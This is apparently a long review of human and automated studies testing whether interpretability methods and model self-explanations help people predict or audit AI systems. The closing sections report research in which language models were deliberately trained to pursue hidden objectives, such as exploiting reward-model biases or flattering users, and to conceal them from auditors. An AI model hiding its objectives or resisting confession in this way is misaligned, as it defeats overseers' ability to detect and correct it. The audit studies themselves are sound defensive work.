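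Even if the objection holds for some units, top exemplars are still poor explanations of those units. If a unit responds to something else at moderate levels, a person who relies on its top exemplars will be wrong about it. The objection matters more for what we conclude about the network. The result shows that people can't predict a unit's moderate responses from its most extreme images. They might do much better with examples from the whole range, which this experiment did not try.

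### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic substitute for human tests. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel presented one at a workshop in March 2024, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The full version is *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel.

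Their program does the same two-choice task using DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that its makers tuned to match human judgments. For each query q, it calculates

D(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

and then converts the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = σ( α × [D(strong query) − D(weak query)] )

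The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that sets the program's confidence. Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its D is 0.30. If the weak query's similarities are 0.35 and 0.40, its D is −0.05. The difference between the two is 0.35. Because this is positive, the program gives the right answer a probability above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks. The researchers fitted α, the only adjustable number, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

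Across units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's. The researchers calculated that this correlation could not exceed about 0.82, because about 30 answers per unit give only a rough estimate of human accuracy. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. This figure was calculated from 14 points, since people had judged two of the networks in several settings. If those settings were the difficulty levels, the large gaps between them would account for part of the agreement.

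The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units people would find easy or hard. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 of these units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units the program rated easiest and worst on those it rated hardest, with random units in between.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would be impossible with human participants. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same pattern appeared during training. The 2023 study had found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability for exemplars.

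The program predicts which units people find easy by comparing only how images look, without any information about the network or what a unit detects. People may do more than compare images, but they wouldn't need to. The program's success fits the suspicion, raised by the experiments that covered part of a photograph, that exemplars help people mostly through overall resemblance. It is also a reason for caution about the researchers' hope that others will train networks to score well on such a measure. The training could produce units whose top photographs look alike without making their responses to ordinary photographs any easier to predict.

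### Are single units the right thing to explain?

Perhaps people struggle because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. One well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network needs to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over several units and uses each unit for several features. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is "not … a natural unit for human understanding" and looked for better components.

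One way to find them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations a and computes

f = the K largest entries of Wa + b, with all others set to zero

â = Df

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖a − â‖². The list f is much longer than a, but only K of its entries can be active at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will then stand for one recognisable thing.

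Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested the general idea on people, using the matrix factorisation from CRAFT instead of an autoencoder. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, split the activity of its whole layer into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often strongest in those photographs. They then gave people the two-choice task with exemplars for either the neuron or its matching pattern.

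They also noticed that people could take a shortcut. If a unit responds to fish scales, the strong references will all show fish and the weak ones might all show dogs, so people can pick the fish without noticing the scales. In two of the three experiments, the researchers therefore chose weak references showing the same kinds of object as the strong ones. About 130 people completed each experiment.

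| Network and weak references | Neurons | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any objects | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, matching objects | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, matching objects | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Patterns were easier for people than neurons in every experiment, and restricting the shortcut widened the gap for ResNet-50 from about five points to nine. The researchers acknowledge that they removed the shortcut only partly. They also checked that the patterns mattered at least as much to the network's output as the neurons did, which rules out the possibility that the patterns were easy to understand but irrelevant to the network.

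Still, the neurons scored over 76%, so the muddle can't fully explain why people find units hard to predict. The reference images again came from the top and bottom of the range. A pattern that is more consistent than a neuron at the top of the range may be just as unpredictable further down.

Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, with its clicking task, did use sparse autoencoders. It analysed responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. For most of these networks, the autoencoder represented each image patch with at most 38 of 7,680 possible features. For each of 559 varied photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction. The features therefore influenced predictions on ordinary photographs, which is closer to what a user would want to know about than a feature's strongest activation on any image.

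People clicked most accurately for a mid-sized network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, with a median score of 0.86. The four "foundation" models, which learn from broad collections of images for use in many tasks, scored between 0.71 and 0.80. Again, networks that performed better on standard tasks did not have more understandable features. Features that responded to a small, definite area were easier to locate, and people's written descriptions of them matched the exemplars better. These correlations are high, but each is based on only six networks.

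As with heatmaps, people's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood. In the description task, they were most confident about features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but these had the lowest score for clicking and the lowest agreement between different people's descriptions.

Everyone in this study saw autoencoder features, so the study can't show that these features are easier to predict than neurons. In other human studies of such features, participants give opinions. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, four people and two AI models rated how clear the synthetic images for 100 features looked. These ratings compare ways of drawing a feature, but they don't test whether anyone can predict when it will be active.

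### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the idea of superposition, argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. A neuron can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "neuron pole". Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

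Cammarata attributes much of the old evidence to InceptionV1's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. This seems to conflict with the human experiments, where newer designs were no easier than InceptionV1 and the program rated more accurate networks lower. But an expert's judgment that a neuron is interpretable doesn't show how well a newcomer can predict it from nine photographs. Giving participants the retrained network in the two-choice task, with both easy and harder queries, would directly test whether it is easier for them to predict.

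Cammarata's account also suggests why people struggle with the harder queries even if most neurons have one main job. Neurons seem to start responding to related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its activity makes sense to someone who has seen the whole range, but a person who had read only the strongest examples, all about the Titanic, might well not expect it to respond to a steam engine. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends partly on how far down into the weak activations one looks, and that the weak activations mostly add related topics.

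This matters less if weak activations have little effect on what a network does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. In the one model they tested this way, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they pruned raised prediction error by just 2.9%.

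A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 other open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold, so a person tracing one prediction in the largest model would have far more to understand. Both tests suggest that researchers can't ignore all but the strongest activity. Neither directly examines the weak responses of a single neuron, though, because a neuron can be among the most active on a token while staying well below its own peak.

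Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, went further by looking at a neuron's effect. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running calculation, which pushes the model towards certain words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

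One of their examples shows what exemplars leave out. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, but someone who saw only the two texts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name. A person who knew about "John" could predict what the neuron does to the model's answer, but would still have to learn which other Johns activate it.

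## Language models: attributions and self-explanations

People who want to predict what a language model will do can ask it to explain its answers, which is impossible with an image classifier. Researchers call the model's response a self-explanation. The model can write out step-by-step reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterward, called a post-hoc explanation.

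Unlike a heatmap, a self-explanation can state a general rule that readers can apply to new cases. But the model may not have used that rule to reach its answer. Models learn to write explanations from text in which people explain their own decisions, so an explanation can sound sensible even when it is wrong about the model.

Free text also makes prediction harder to test. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so most experiments stick to yes/no questions or very short answers. A self-explanation usually contains the answer, so people have nothing left to predict about the original question. Researchers therefore use counterfactual simulation and ask people to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, which serves as the altered input.

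### Eagles, penguins and pork belly

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to free-text explanations. In its opening example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

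GPT-4 did something similar with a real question. It answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues used StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten follow-up questions. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They found an implied answer for about 59% of the questions. For those, the implied answer matched the model's actual answer about 80% of the time, a share that Chen and colleagues call precision. Precision ranged from 77% to 84% across the two models and both kinds of explanation. Chains of thought were no more precise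 than post-hoc explanations, although the model writes a chain of thought before it answers.

Precision also had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with other annotators' ratings of the explanations for factual accuracy and logic, whereas the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to produce explanations people approve of may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

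The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without them. Many people would guess GPT-4's answer about penguins correctly without an explanation, because they know penguins can't fly.

### Twenty-eight people and two simulator models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Its 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up "yes" or "no". In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The rounds always came in that order, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

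The researchers took 50 questions and wrote follow-ups to each in seven ways. Three sets came from language models given a general instruction to write a related question. The other four sets came from specific edits, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" One kind of edit added a condition meant to reverse the answer. For example, the researchers took a question about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley and specified that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

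| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
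| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points overall. It rose by four points on the questions with specific edits and hardly changed on those that language models wrote freely. But each row covers only 100 questions, so even the largest gain is only six more correct answers. If we treat all 700 predictions as independent, the margin of error on the overall gain is about five points, so the explanations may not have helped.

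Participants' average confidence still rose, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some written comments show how an explanation could mislead them. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers give this as a case where a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

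People's 63% accuracy is less at odds with the 80% precision in the earlier study than it seems. Chen and colleagues left out questions where the explanation implied no answer, whereas these participants always had to choose. If people were right 80% of the time on 59% of questions and guessed on the rest, they would score

0.59 × 80% + 0.41 × 50% ≈ 68%

The researchers also gave the task to two simulator models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with two points for people. But the simulators could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer.

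This scoring rule accounts for much of the difference. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 56.6% of questions without explanations and on 91.4% with them. Its reported accuracy rose 33 points, from 47.6% to 80.7%. When it did guess, it was right 84.3% of the time without explanations and 88.2% with them. If it had guessed at random on the questions it declined, its accuracy would have risen 16 points, from about 69% to 85%.

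Explanations also helped the simulators on different kinds of questions than they helped people. People gained most on questions with added facts, where GPT-4.1 gained less than two points because it was already more than 80% accurate. On questions that language models wrote freely, GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 21 points and people gained nothing. The simulators' yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

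Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), GPT-4's agreement with their human annotators was 0.49, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.50. The annotators followed detailed instructions about what an explanation implies, which leaves less room for people and simulators to reason differently.

Some researchers have replaced human participants with programs. SimEvals, a method from 2022, trains a program on the information a person would see, so that researchers can screen explanations before running a user study. ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark, uses a language model to predict another model's answers. On average, none of the explanation methods tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

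### Attributions turned into sentences

Attributions can also explain a language model's answer, but they are scores on words or sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026), who ran the StrategyQA study, put both attributions and self-explanations into words so they could compare them. They used three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find which most affected the answer. A template then turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the relevant text.

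A simulator model, GPT-5 mini, made all the predictions, and no humans took part. It saw the passage, one question with the model's answer, and a second question about the same passage. It then predicted the model's second answer, with and without an explanation of the first. The table shows how much explanations raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer over 1,204 pairs of questions, as a range across the three models.

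| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Whole sentences helped but isolated words did not, which is plausible because a word means little without its context. Combining the two was worse than using the sentence alone. Attributions rewritten by a language model were more fluent but less useful than the plain template sentences.

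Hong and Roth also gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three quarters of the gain for Llama therefore came from information that helped predict any of the three, so the large gain from chains of thought doesn't show that they reveal much about a particular model.

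One of their examples suggests that this information might correct the simulator's reading of a passage. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted a date. After seeing the chain of thought, which noted the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Correcting the misreading would help the simulator predict any model that reads carefully.

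### Eighteen models and a normalised gain

Earlier tests of whether self-explanations are truthful often planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether a model that followed the hint admitted it. Newer models tend to ignore such hints, which makes the test uninformative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much explanations helped simulators predict the behavior of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

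They also wanted to avoid follow-up questions that test a model's factual knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea is as heavy as a dollar bill, someone would need to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation can't show.

The researchers therefore used real records, mostly from tables on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. A model might read a patient's details, predict whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. The simulator then predicted the model's answer for another patient in the same dataset who differed in at most two respects. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and five simulator models.

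If a simulator is already 90% accurate, an explanation can add at most ten points. Mayne and colleagues allow for this with a measure they call normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, average accuracy rose from 74.00% to 81.38%, so

normalised gain = (81.38 − 74.00) / (100 − 74.00) = 7.38 / 26.00 ≈ 28%

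Out of every 100 predictions, the simulators got 26 wrong without explanations and about 19 wrong with them, a reduction of roughly 28%.

The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size, larger models didn't reliably do better. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. For some models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse.

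In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who relied on the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice in the second case and seen no sign that gender mattered.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. The label is a little too strong, because it can include cases where the simulators would have been wrong without the explanation.

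The objection to the passage experiment also applies here. The researchers tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Explained models | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
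| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations helped more than another model's explanations in every family, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But another model's explanations gave the simulators about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

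The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2% with Gemini 3 Flash (a normalised gain of 23%) and from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B (a normalised gain of 34%). One reason is that the weaker simulators predicted too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. If people don't share this tendency, they have less to gain from explanations that correct it.

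A blog post by Mayne, Kang and colleagues describes the measure as testing whether explanations help "people" predict a model's behavior, but no people made predictions in the study.

These experiments also gave conflicting results on which kind of self-explanation works best. Chains of thought were far better than post-hoc explanations in the passage experiment, but the two were about equally useful to the simulators in the StrategyQA study. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations for users helped more than their raw reasoning. The raw reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so its useful parts may have been harder to find.

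### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

A simulator model has often seen the task, or a very similar one, during training. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which repeats and extends *ConSim*, a study that used language models to test concept-based explanations of text classifiers.

Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and labels each person a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The simulator receives some labelled biographies with explanations, then has to predict the classifier's label for a new one. It can ignore the explanations and name the profession itself, which is the machine equivalent of belief projection. If its answers usually match the classifier's, it will score well without having learned anything about the classifier.

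Balancing the test set doesn't fully solve the problem. The classifier was right on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task description and the possible labels scored above 70%. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

Language models and text classifiers evidently make some of the same mistakes, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous or mislabeled.

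Concepts, attributions and written reasons all changed the simulators' predictions very little. On the biographies, one explanation method described dentists with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another associated "Professor" and "Ph.D." with not being a dentist, but the average scores were identical. Explanations helped most on a set of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators couldn't easily solve the task themselves. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate.

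*ConSim* tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the labels with names such as "Class_1", so that the simulator would need the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation that only named the class, such as by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method. With the class names, the simulator could again solve the task itself.

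The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. Poché and colleagues also say they haven't shown that simulators ignore explanations altogether.

The shortcut can't by itself produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues report, because a simulator that ignores explanations scores the same with and without them. If anything, the shortcut would make a useful explanation look useless. But the gains from other models' explanations suggest that an explanation can raise a simulator's score by helping it solve the task, without revealing much about the particular model. Either way, a simulator's gain is a poor estimate of a person's. In the one study here that tested both on the same kind of question, people gained only two points.

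### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

People also use a model's reasoning to check whether its answer is right. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how the layout of the reasoning affects this checking. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked at GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. The study measures error-finding rather than simulatability, because participants did not predict the model's answers.

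The researchers chose problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some altered and some not.

| Format | Found the inserted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Liked best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
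| Most common result of several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan first, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Reusable template filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People found nearly every error in an ordinary chain of thought, so the results don't show that displaying the reasoning is useless. Adding a plan or a template seems to have made errors harder to find. But four of the formats, including the chain of thought and the plan, had only six altered solutions each, so their scores depend heavily on how obvious those errors were. Participants could also spot an error by comparing versions of the same problem, which they couldn't do with a single answer from a chatbot.

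There is little evidence for the claim, stressed by Lim and colleagues, that people preferred formats that served them less well. The plan format beat the ordinary chain of thought by 13 votes to 11. The series of smaller problems, the format most people called best for locating errors, was the second best for finding them. It also had the highest rate of false alarms, but with around 25 correct solutions judged per format, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three answers.

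## Finding flaws that nobody has pointed out

The people who checked GPT-5's solutions knew they were looking for errors, and each solution dealt with a single problem. Someone who has to approve a model before a hospital uses it has a harder job, because the model may rely on something it shouldn't, and nobody has said whether it does or what the flaw would look like.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the images.

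### Planting a cue

The researchers used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five age groups. They planted each spurious cue by adding it to the training images of only one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" group, so the network could learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever it saw the tag. The other cues were an easily visible pattern of stripes and a blurred background, which people may not notice.

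To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they calculated

spurious score = P( output with the cue = c | output without the cue ≠ c )

where c is the class that had the cue in training. A network counted as flawed if the score was above 0.85, meaning that the cue nearly always switched its output to c. It counted as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps from four methods: the simple gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as floppy ears. The user supplies images that show the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations h from those of other images. The classifier's weights v point in the direction of the concept, and

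sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to h) · v

A positive value means that moving the activations towards "floppy ears" raises the score for the class.

The last method, influence functions, ranks training images by how much the network's error on a test image would change if each one had counted for more in training. The top-ranked images are exemplars, but the method picks them for their effect on training rather than for how strongly they activate a unit.

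### When the explanations revealed the cue

For tagged hand X-rays, the flawed networks' heatmaps resembled a map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the blur, it was at most 0.21. Heatmaps can therefore reveal a visible cue if someone looks at an image that contains it.

An overseer who doesn't suspect the tag may never do so. If one X-ray in 100 has the tag, someone who looks at 50 random heatmaps has a chance of

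1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

of coming across it even once. (The heatmaps that helped people predict a husky classifier avoided this problem, because every photograph has a background.) Finding a highlighted tag wouldn't settle the matter either. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged X-rays to normal networks, the heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map of the tag alone.

On X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, though, scores in this range mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. The difference is of little use to someone who has only one network, because they can't see what its heatmaps would look like without the flaw.

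TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, gave no sign that anything was wrong. A user would therefore have to suspect the tag before TCAV could confirm it.

Influence functions gave similar results. For a tagged X-ray, many of the top-ranked training images also had tags, but the user had to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the images shared. Also, more of the top-ranked images came from the same class as the test image in flawed networks. Researchers often take this as a good sign, so it could make a flawed network look more trustworthy.

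### Would you recommend this model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

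| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, flawed model | Told, normal model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who hadn't been warned did not clearly reject the flawed model, whichever explanation they were given. Among people who had been warned, only those given TCAV clearly rejected it, and the researchers found TCAV effective only for visible cues.

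The ratings are a little more favourable to explanations than this conclusion suggests. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among those who saw no explanation, a difference the researchers mark as significant. The normal model's median stayed at 4. The warning didn't widen this one-point gap, and with TCAV it lowered the ratings of both models by one point. People who saw influential images gave both models the same median rating, so these images seem to have made people more cautious in general.

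A drop in the median rating from 4 to 3 is a weak response to a model that changes its answer whenever it sees a planted cue. A median on a five-point scale is also a coarse measure, and a low rating doesn't show that a person had identified the cue.

### A reply that used no participants

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. In one of their checks, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, and an ideal heatmap scored 1.

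The researchers propose training a program to look at an explanation and guess whether the network behind it is flawed. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the program on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The program's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and random guessing would give 50%.

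| Cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

Even on images from the affected class that didn't contain the cue, the program's accuracy was 84% to 90% with heatmaps and 88% to 94% with influential images. The influential images may have done better because the affected class's training images contain the cue even when the test image doesn't.

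These results show that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but they don't show that people benefit from it. No people took part, and Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often imperceptible to users. The program also had labelled examples, which an overseer with one unfamiliar network would lack. It learned from 140 networks labelled as flawed or normal, and all the flawed ones relied on the same cue. Nobody named the cue, but the program's training included many examples of its effects.

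### The blind audit of 2025

Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues couldn't investigate further when an explanation looked odd, whereas auditors can question the model, read its training data and run their own tests.

Marks and colleagues (2025) organised one at the AI company Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of the language model Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when this went against what users wanted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they invented 52 biases for these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and taught the model about them. They then trained it to conceal its objective.

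Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed.

The teams with access to the weights could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features. Researchers usually work out what a feature means from its exemplars, the texts that activate it most. VentureBeat reports that some features were active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even on harmless questions. But the audit can't show how much the features or their exemplars contributed, because every team that had the weights also had the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes much of the success to the data. Researchers also found that the model sometimes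 revealed the objective without their looking inside it, when they made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

Four teams are also too few to show much about access. If access made no difference and one team failed because of bad luck or less skill, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

Few experts are available for such audits, and nobody can repeat one after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers describe interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data as key to success. However, they tested the agent on the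 same audit they had used to develop it, and they warn that it sometimes struggles with things a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation.

### Investigators with and without tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour.

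The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many opening passages, had the target model continue them as plain text, and returned the results to the agent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four points.

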